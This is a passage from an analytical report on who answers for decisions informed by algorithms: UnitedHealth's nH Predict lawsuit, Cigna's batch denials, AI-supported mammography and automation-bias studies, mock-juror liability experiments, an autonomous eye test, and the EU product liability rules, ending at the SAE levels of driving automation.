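Front-line coordinators can thus approve care but not refuse it, however short the estimated stay is. Spanish police officers are similarly limited with VioGén scores, which they can only raise.

Coordinators decide when a case comes up for review and whether a doctor sees it. The company says that nH Predict helps them choose the review date, when they collect the patient's records and either approve more days or refer the case to a doctor, but that they remain responsible for the schedule. A patient with an earlier review date can lose coverage earlier. So even if a doctor makes every refusal, as the company says, the estimate could still influence which patients the doctor reviews and when. If managers also judged coordinators by how closely stays matched the projection, coordinators would have a reason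 to refer patients who stayed longer than projected.

Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, says in her declaration that before May 2023 reviewers used to run an nH Predict report when they referred a request for admission to a medical director. UnitedHealth Group maintains that the directors never relied on the program to refuse such requests. That may be true, but a refusal letter in a patient's file can't show what the director was thinking.

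### The promise in the plan documents

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then refused to pay for more. Appeals on his behalf didn't restore the coverage, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another patient's estate sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. By April 2024 the case concerned eight patients. Those still alive brought the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) together with the estates, relatives or representatives of the others.

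The patients' lawyers say UnitedHealth stopped paying for most of them after 8 to 19 days and refused to cover any such care for one. These similar lengths prove little unless we know what nH Predict projected for each patient. Refusals that consistently fell on the projected day, whatever the patient's condition, would be strong evidence of shadowing.

On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act displaces state-law claims that would require the court to decide whether a patient deserved more benefits or whether a clinical judgement was reasonable. He let two claims continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in a contract. The insurer's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, so the court could compare what the company did with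 what it had promised. In June 2025 he confirmed that the two claims covered only breaches of those documents.

The case therefore depends partly on how the insurer worded its documents. An insurer that had promised only to "review" each claim might have escaped the suit. A physician who reads the records, considers the estimate and refuses coverage has clearly made the decision, and no physician has made it if the program sends out refusals with nobody looking. The wording is harder to apply when a physician or nurse signs the refusal but in practice repeats the projection. The patients say that this breaks the promise, and UnitedHealth says that it doesn't happen. Even if the patients win, they will have established only that the company used the wrong process, not that each of them needed more care.

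The patients also have to show a loss. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that they paid premiums for a claims review that nH Predict replaced. In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) added a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, which prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The patients reply that the doctrine shouldn't protect a practice the company never disclosed to the regulator.

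### Discovery and the managers behind the decision

Before a US trial, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer written questions, a process known as discovery. UnitedHealth asked to begin with whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025, and on 9 March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to produce, among other things:

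- policies and training materials, with the names of everyone who trained staff in nH Predict;
- records on the performance, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care, going back to November 2017;
- documents on how the program works, its design goals and expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions;
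- the records of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board on nH Predict, and the names of the board's members;
- any savings on this care that the company expected from buying naviHealth;
- the names of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

UnitedHealth had argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators don't refuse coverage, but Elkins found records about the measures directly relevant. The order covers the managers who set the incentives and the board that was supposed to oversee the program, whereas Walter's appeal concerned one patient.

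She didn't require the company to produce the program's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because she wasn't persuaded that they mattered to the contract claims. This makes sense if the question is who made the decisions, since source code can't show whether a nurse feared for her job. Similarly, the family of Stefany González Escarramán won compensation from the Spanish State without access to VioGén's weights. But without the data, the patients can't test, for instance, whether the estimates are systematically too short for people with a particular condition.

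The order makes no finding about what UnitedHealth did. Elkins expressly left open whether the company uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker, whose latest listed major filing is dated 18 September 2026, showed no decision to certify a class and no ruling on the merits.

Discovery has also been slow. The court gave the company until 29 April to hand over the documents, a month longer than planned, after the company's lawyers cited the volume of data and records going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The court granted another extension in its *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). In May, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for requesting class status and December 2027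 for being ready for trial. Those dates may since have moved, because the court told the parties to propose further extensions in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September. The parties have also asked the court to keep some material sealed, so the public may not see everything the patients' lawyers learn.

Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar suit. Joanne Barrows and Susan Hagood's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used nH Predict to override the judgement of patients' own doctors.

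### Testing the "90% error rate"

The first paragraph of the Lokken estate's original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth knew the program had a "90% error rate", the best-known number in the dispute. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed and that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Suppose the insurer refuses 100,000 requests. By the complaint's figures, 200 patients appeal and 180 win. Nobody re-examines the other 99,800 refusals, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that the reversal rate among appeals applies to the other refusals. But some patients with strong cases may be too ill or confused to appeal.

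The 90% figure concerns reversals of the insurer's decisions, so it isn't the prediction's error rate either. nH Predict's error would be the difference between the number of days it predicts and the number a patient needed. In a reversal, the second reviewer sometimes has documents that the first one lacked.

Other figures cover different groups of refusals. The first three rows below come from HEALTH CARE un-covered, which attributes the second and third to federal investigators. The last row comes from an April 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, whose reviewers re-examined a random sample of refusals by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers.

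| Finding | Refusals examined | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% reversed | Appealed refusals of prior authorisation in all Medicare Advantage plans, 2023 | Only about 12% of refusals led to an appeal |
| About 95% reversed | Appealed refusals of skilled nursing stays | Includes only appeals |
| 97% reversed | Appealed refusals of requests that naviHealth processed | Includes only appeals |
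| 13% met Medicare's coverage rules | Random sample of refused prior authorisations, June 2019 | Covers all kinds of care and predates UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict |

The first row gives a more useful minimum for mistaken refusals than the complaint does. Insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, so about 384,000 refusals were appealed and at least 307,000 were reversed. That is nearly 10% of all refusals, not counting mistakes that nobody appealed. The second and third rows show that appeals against these refusals nearly always succeed, which is a serious criticism of the first decisions. But naviHealth's reversal rate is only slightly above the general one, so the comparison is weak evidence that its program made matters worse.

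The inspector general's method is the best of these because it doesn't depend on who appealed. Its figure of 13% is far below 90%, but it still means about one refusal in eight was for care that Medicare's rules would have covered.

In October 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate investigations subcommittee published figures on UnitedHealthcare's refusals. As the plaintiffs cite them, the insurer refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict in July 2019, so the timing fits the patients' theory. However, these were mostly decisions about whether a stay could begin, while Lokken's estate complains about a stay that ended too soon. The total also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict. The Senate staff's separate figure for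 skilled nursing facilities avoids this second problem, and it rose about ninefold. Even that figure doesn't show how much of the rise was due to the program rather than to naviHealth's new staff and procedures or the pandemic.

UnitedHealth Group points out that the Senate staff examined other tools, including a model for automatic approvals and a proposed system to flag refusals that patients were likely to appeal. The second could make reversal rates misleading, because an insurer that could predict appeals could lower its rate by approving care for the patients likely to appeal, without treating the others any better.

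### Cigna's batches of signatures

The insurer Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", raises the same question about a doctor's signature, although it doesn't make predictions. It checks whether Cigna covers the billed procedure for the patient's diagnosis. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches for claims that failed this check, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

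Cigna says PxDx speeds up payment for common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments, and doesn't prevent care because it operates after the patient has received the care. The patient may still have to pay the bill. Someone in Lokken's position has to decide whether to stay in the facility without knowing who will pay.

If the reported times are right, they are nearly conclusive, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The doctors were formally consulting but in practice confirmed whole batches. Review time is a much poorer test for nH Predict. A medical director could spend twenty minutes on a patient's records and still start from the projected date, or depart from it after two minutes because of one decisive nursing note.

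The uniform process also helps Cigna's members argue that a court should hear their claims together. On 30 October 2026 they asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). UnitedHealth opposes a class on the ground that its patients' claims involve highly individual circumstances, but the patients dispute that the company treated them as individuals.

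### Rules on algorithms in coverage decisions

A federal rule issued in April 2023 applies to Medicare Advantage coverage from January 2024. It requires insurers to decide medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances and to consider the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare said that an insurer may use software to help predict a length of stay but can't end care on the basis of that prediction alone. The insurer must reassess the patient's condition before it announces the end of coverage.

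The guidance describes almost exactly what went wrong in Walter's case, but the word "alone" sets a low standard. An insurer that held staff to a 1% target could still have a doctor look at each file and add a sentence about the patient's walking. The file would show an individual assessment even if the doctor would have reached a different conclusion without the estimate. Patients also can't easily enforce the rule in court, because the Medicare Act blocks most claims that would test the quality of a clinical decision, so they depend on appeals and the agency's audits.

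California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that the state regulates. Software for reviewing care must use the patient's own history and circumstances, can't rely solely on group data, and can't replace a health professional's decision. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Insurers must periodically review how the software performs and let state regulators inspect it. The law probably does little for Medicare Advantage members, since federal law displaces most state regulation of their plans.

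SB 1120 specifies who must make the decision, but it sets no minimum time for reading a file and doesn't ban targets tied to a projection, so a doctor who simply follows the software's estimate could appear to comply. It is similarly difficult to decide when human involvement is meaningful under European law. Regulators could learn more by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals, as the inspector general's reviewers did for June 2019. To find out whether the estimate had influenced the original decisions, regulators would also need the doctors who made them to record their own view before seeing the estimate, as Ujué Agudo suggests for users of VioGén.

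## Medical images: one task at several levels of automation

In breast screening, a radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) examines a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, to judge whether the woman should come back for more tests. Many European programmes have two radiologists do this independently because each misses some cancers. AI can act as another reader, decide which mammograms need two radiologists, or clear normal-looking ones without a radiologist. In eye screening for people with diabetes, it can make the diagnosis with no specialist involved. The table shows how the human role shrinks as automation increases.

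| Arrangement | Who reads the scan | Who signs the result | Who answers first for a missed disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as second or third reader | One or two radiologists, and the software separately | Radiologists | The radiologists and their clinic |
| AI that sorts scans | One radiologist for most scans, two for the riskiest | Radiologists | The radiologists and their clinic |
| AI that clears normal scans | The software alone, if it finds nothing suspicious | Nobody who has seen the scan | Unsettled |
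| AI that diagnoses alone | The software | Nobody who has interpreted the image | The maker, if it has accepted liability |

### AI as an extra reader

Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study tested the software both as a replacement for one radiologist and as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the second arrangement. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the software's result. Any scan that the software scored above a set limit then went to a consensus conference (where doctors discuss doubtful cases), even if neither radiologist had selected it.

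The radiologists in this arrangement consult the software. They form their own view first, and at the conference they can reject what the software flagged as suspicious. They also sign the result, so they have to answer for it.

Replacing one of the two radiologists saves more work but removes a safeguard, because no other doctor looks at a scan that the remaining radiologist and the software both pass as normal. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with the software still found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists and called back 4% fewer women, though the true difference in cancers found could have been anywhere from zero to 9%.

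### Sorting scans in Sweden

Another Swedish study, MASAI, is the strongest test of AI in breast screening so far because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image, as Lund University explains.

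With the software, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Some small tumours would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers doesn't prove that the women benefited. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last round.

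Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

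Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was higher in the software group (80.5%) than in the other group (73.8%). The first figure is roughly 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), so any harmless tumours among the extra detections also raise the sensitivity. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Radiologists still signed every result in MASAI, but for most scans one doctor was responsible for a reading that two would previously have shared. Whoever set the limit at 10 decided which women got a second doctor. A software update can also change which women get one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers,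 both versions gave it to only about 45%, so under MASAI's rule more than half of those scans would have gone to a single radiologist.

### A tag and a safety net in Germany

The German PRAIM study was much larger but let radiologists choose whether to use the software for each scan. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one of the two radiologists used the software for 260,739 of them.

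The software, from the Berlin company Vara, classified about 57% of the scans as clearly unsuspicious and tagged them "normal" before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these scans normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They called back slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, though that difference could be due to chance.

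These rates are adjusted estimates, because the radiologists' choices of software could have skewed the comparison. Some used Vara's software to read scans tagged "normal" quickly, then switched to their usual program for harder ones. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with either program. Their checks support the correction, but the evidence is weaker than random assignment would provide, and some of the researchers work for Vara. The study also doesn't yet show whether the software reduces interval cancers. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never spread, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women.

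PRAIM is unusually useful for studying accountability because it recorded what radiologists did with the software's alerts. Of the 2,233 alerts the safety net showed, radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, so they were not just repeating the software's output. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were right, but if a woman whose alert was rejected later develops cancer, the alert will be on record.

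The effect of the "normal" tag was less certain. Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan with the tag, compared with 30 seconds on one with neither tag nor alert. They sent 5.2% of the tagged scans to a consensus conference, compared with 5.1% of scans that the software also considered normal but that both radiologists reported without it. However, they found cancer in about one in 7,700 of the tagged scans, compared with one in 4,300 in the control group. The tag may have made them less alert to subtle cancers, but these rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists' habit of switching programs could also explain the difference.

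### Scans that no doctor reads

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal". The reading workload would have fallen by 57%. Radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without the software, and 15% fewer women would have had to come back.

Among the women whose radiologists used the software, 1,905 were called back even though it had tagged their scans "normal", and 20 of them had cancer. Clearing those scans automatically would have spared the other 1,885 women a needless recall but missed the 20 cancers, about 1% of all cancers found in the group.

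Other software may be less suitable for deciding which scans go unread. In a US study reported by Imaging Technology News (2025), an AI system sorted digital mammograms into low, intermediate and elevated risk. Leaving the low-risk mammograms unread would have removed 58% of the reading, but 6% of the cancers were among them. Radiologists who read every mammogram missed 11% of the cancers. The software missed a smaller share at its step, but radiologists would also have missed some cancers in the mammograms left for them to read.

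This arrangement already exists outside breast screening. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without abnormalities and leaves the others to radiologists.

If no radiologist has seen a scan, none can answer for it, but the people who chose the threshold can answer for the policy, as in the bridge example. In PRAIM, the developers set the threshold so that the software would tag about 60% of scans as normal. Tagging a smaller share would probably have missed fewer cancers and saved less work. A screening programme that knew the figures and adopted that threshold would share responsibility for the choice with Vara.

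In *When Doctors and AI Interact* (2022), the philosopher Mario Verdicchio and the legal scholar Andrea Perin oppose full automation in medicine. They argue that a responsible agent must be able to recognise an act as its own and to respond to rules and sanctions. Because software can do neither, they conclude that humans have to keep meaningful control and answer for its errors. This is a good reason not to hold software responsible, but it doesn't follow that a doctor must look at every scan, because the humans in control could be those who set and monitor the threshold.

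### When the software is wrong

When radiologists do read the scan, their signature provides less assurance if they repeat the software's errors. The best-known demonstration is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. It asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

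| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared results with right and wrong suggestions, so we can't tell from it how these radiologists would have done alone. Real screening software doesn't usually suggest a full rating for every scan.

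Two studies from 2025 support the idea that experience makes readers less susceptible to AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback reduced the accuracy of radiography students by 9.6% and that of qualified radiographers by 4.3%.

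An eye-tracking experiment published in July 2026 found that the kind of error the software makes also affects how well people read mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 cases on their own and then, six weeks later, with commercial AI software. On the cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, they did better with it, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% when working alone.

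The readers also looked less closely at the cancers that the software had missed, fixing their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain such a large loss of sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The sample included only 14 missed cancers, and the software's errors were far more common than in ordinary screening.

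These experiments are compatible with MASAI and PRAIM because they concentrate on cases where the software fails, while the screening studies also include its successes. Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a week after the eye-tracking study, the same journal published a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. A programme can therefore find more cancers overall while its radiologists become worse at catching the ones the software misses.

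### What mock jurors blamed

The law could give radiologists a further reason to agree with the software. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. Participants read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or cancer (682 participants) on a scan, and judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

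The researchers varied only what participants learned about the AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share of participants who sided against the radiologist.

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
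| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. Participants were much more likely to blame the radiologist if the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed and been overruled. If the AI had missed it too, participants were not clearly less likely to blame the radiologist unless they knew how rarely the AI missed anything. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic", so learning that it makes errors gives them more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it.

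That explanation fits the last row better than the third. An error rate of 1% makes the software look very good, and participants may have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if even such a good system misses it. If Bernstein is right, evidence of any error rate should help the defence. But if the apparent difficulty of seeing the bleed matters instead, a radiologist gains little from showing that a poor system missed it too.

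The participants gave their verdicts after reading a short story. A real jury hears expert witnesses, sees the scan and has to reach a decision together, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts in actual trials. The differences between the groups are more informative.

### Why a cautious radiologist may follow the software

The threshold from the bridge example shows how these verdicts could affect a radiologist's decisions. Suppose that losing a lawsuit is 100 times as bad for her as the time and trouble of ordering another test, and that every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit. With no AI, she would lose 56.3% of those suits, so a miss is on average 56.3 times as bad for her as ordering the test. If she thought only of herself, she would order the test when the chance of a bleed exceeded 1/56.3, or 1.8%. If the AI flags the scan, a miss is on average 72.9 times as bad as ordering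 the test, and the threshold falls to 1.4%. If the AI clears the scan, the threshold rises to 2.0%.

Now suppose she has examined the scan, taken the software's opinion into account and put the chance of a bleed at 1.6%. She orders the test only if the AI flagged the scan, although her medical judgement is the same either way. In this report's terms, she is shadowing the software for legal protection. Albright suspects that Kentucky judges follow bail recommendations for the same reason.

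Telling jurors the error rates reduces the blame on the radiologist but may not remove her incentive to agree with the AI, because disagreeing remained riskier by about the same proportion. In the brain-bleed case, participants who didn't know the error rates sided against her 1.46 times as often when she had overruled the AI's flag as when the AI had also missed the bleed. When participants knew the error rates, the ratio was 1.44. In the cancer case, it was 1.24 without the error rates and 1.30 with them.

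The calculated thresholds differ only modestly, and a radiologist already has good reason to fear missing a finding. According to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*, 71% of US malpractice claims in radiology involve diagnostic errors, and the average payment was about $344,000 from 2010 to 2025. The patient or insurer pays for a needless extra scan, which rarely does enough harm to justify a lawsuit. The AI may add to this pressure mostly by leaving a record. A family that might never have learned of a faint bleed can now find a dated alert and the radiologist's rejection of it. The experiment can't measure this effect, because all of its patients had already sued.

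Some deference to the machine would help patients. The 204 cancers that PRAIM's safety net caught would otherwise have been missed at that screening, and in Douer and Meyer's experiments, people who judged poorly would have done better to copy the more accurate machine. The legal pressure does harm when the radiologist has good grounds to disagree. If the radiologists in PRAIM had accepted every alert to protect themselves, another 1,156 scans would have counted as suspicious, however sure the radiologists were that those scans were normal.

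Judgments about treatment show a similar pattern among Americans and Germans. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and harmed a patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts and don't use lay juries in such cases.

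The patient in the story received either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. US participants rated a non-standard dose at 5.16 out of 7 for reasonableness when the AI had recommended it, but at 4.74 when the physician had rejected the AI's recommendation of a standard dose. The treatment and the harm were the same, so the AI's recommendation must have made the difference. German physicians made the same distinction, but German laypeople didn't. None of the three groups clearly faulted the physician for following the AI.

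### Looking twice

The way a radiologist uses the software can also change how people judge her. Bernstein and colleagues tested this with 282 participants in a follow-up published in 2026. The AI had again flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. In one version, she looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result already available. In the other, she read it first without the result and then again with it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants found her at fault after one look and 53% after two.

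The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, jurors may see looking twice as careful professional judgement and looking once as passive deference to the machine. Deference would be an odd conclusion, since the radiologist in the story had overruled the machine. Jurors may just have thought that she took more care when she looked twice.

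Reading alone first also has a medical purpose, since it lets the radiologist form her own view before the software can influence it. PRAIM's safety net worked this way, but its "normal" tag didn't. Reading alone first also leaves a record of her unaided view, as Ujué Agudo proposes for the Spanish police. Looking twice takes longer, however, and according to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether it would protect a radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

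Thomas Dratsch, who led the 2023 experiment, suggests in an article by the radiology society RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce automation bias. The flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick supports this, but its participants were accountable for their accuracy. If courts treat disagreement with the software as a sign of carelessness, they will instead hold radiologists accountable for agreeing with it, as naviHealth did with its staff by setting targets.

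### An eye test without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. Early treatment can prevent blindness, but many patients never see an eye specialist. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which is used in primary care offices to detect this damage. It was the first device allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image.

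A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software returns an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months. It can also reject photographs that aren't good enough. The primary-care doctor decides whom to test and arranges the referral, but usually isn't trained to judge the photographs. Asking that doctor to approve each result would only make the doctor a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for errors they had little ability to prevent.

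The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, instead accepts liability for the diagnosis and carries malpractice insurance. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, argues that a company selling an autonomous diagnosis should answer for it as a doctor would. This liability covers the software's result when the office uses the device as authorised. An office that tests the wrong patients or forgets to send a referral is still responsible for those mistakes.

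In the trial behind its authorisation, with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, the software detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. It missed roughly one in eight patients who needed a referral, but a company can insure against errors that occur at a known rate. Suppose the software tests 100,000 people, 20,000 of whom have the disease, and misses 13% of them, or 2,600. If one miss in a thousand led to a payment of $300,000, the total would be $780,000, or $7.80 per test, which the company could include in its price.

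The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants this to be the general rule. Under its 2019 policy, developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for misdiagnoses and system failures, including by carrying insurance. The AMA argues that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent harm. If someone requires doctors to use a system in a way that stops them from reducing its risks, the AMA wants that party to be liable.

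The AMA has an interest in limiting doctors' liability, but its argument is sound for the eye test, where only the maker can examine and correct the software. The argument is harder to apply to mammography, because a radiologist can see the image and overrule the software, so the maker can say that the final decision was hers. Makers therefore have a commercial reason to call their products assistive, even if the radiologist has only 16 seconds for each scan. A hospital buying such a product could ask for a contract in which the maker shares the cost of claims, but the patient would usually still sue the hospital or the doctor.

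### The EU's new rules for software makers

In the European Union, a patient will soon find it easier to claim directly from the maker. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't negligent. Lawyers disputed whether the old directive, written with physical goods in mind, covered software sold on its own. The new one expressly includes software and AI systems, whether installed or used over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

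Several of its rules address problems that patients face with medical AI:

- A maker remains liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from its own updates or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM and changed the AI models three times.
- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented a plausible claim. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
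- If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, once the patient shows that this is likely. The maker can then try to disprove it.
- A maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that somebody else, such as a radiologist, also contributed to the harm. Nor can it exclude its liability to the patient by contract.

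The fourth rule makes it harder for a company to use the radiologist as a moral crumple zone. If defective software tagged a visible tumour as normal and a hurried radiologist agreed, the patient could claim full compensation from the maker. The maker might then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

But a wrong result doesn't prove a defect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. No screening method finds every cancer, so a maker whose software performed as well as its published tests could argue that one missed tumour was an expected error. A patient would have a stronger case if the software did much worse on a certain type of scanner or for women with dense breasts, and the maker hadn't tested for this or warned anyone. The eye test's maker has promised more than the directive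 requires, because it accepts liability for the diagnosis itself.

The directive also doesn't change doctors' liability, which remains subject to national negligence rules. Software placed on the market before the date stays under the old law, unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. For some years, two women with the same missed tumour could therefore have different rights, depending on when their clinics' software reached the market.

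### What courts have decided

Courts have tested very little of this. No widely reported judgment has decided whether a radiologist was negligent for overruling an AI system or for following one, and no patient is publicly known to have tested Digital Diagnostics' promise in court. Courts can't rule under the new directive until its rules apply. Many malpractice claims also end in private settlements, which set no precedent.

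In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* noted that courts in the UK and Ireland had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for medical AI. Five years later, *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* still described the law as ambiguous, with liability traditionally falling on clinicians. Hospitals and insurers have to set rules before courts settle who is liable, so a mock-jury result may affect how radiologists work even if no real jury reaches the same verdict. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the follow-up experiment, told Radiology Business that such findings can help a hospital decide whether to buy an AI product, how its doctors should use it and whether to settle a case.

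## Automated driving: the human who watches the machine

An automated car predicts where people and other vehicles will be over the next few seconds, then steers or brakes. Nobody can review each prediction before the car acts on it, the way a radiologist can spend half a minute on a scan. The human can only supervise, by watching the road and taking over when the car seems to be going wrong. Courts have also decided more about automated driving than about medical AI. One court has sentenced a supervisor, and a jury in another has divided the fault for a death between a driver and a carmaker.

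### Six levels of driving automation

Engineers and regulators usually describe automated cars with a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | What the car does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Helps with either steering or speed | Drive |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watch the road constantly and step in without being asked |
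| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing while those conditions last |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere | Nothing |

Drivers must monitor the road continuously at level 2 but not at level 3. A level 2 driver is supervising the car, so a driver who fails to notice a pedestrian has failed at the task, even if the car was steering. A level 3 driver may read a book, and has failed only if they do not take over when the car issues a takeover request.

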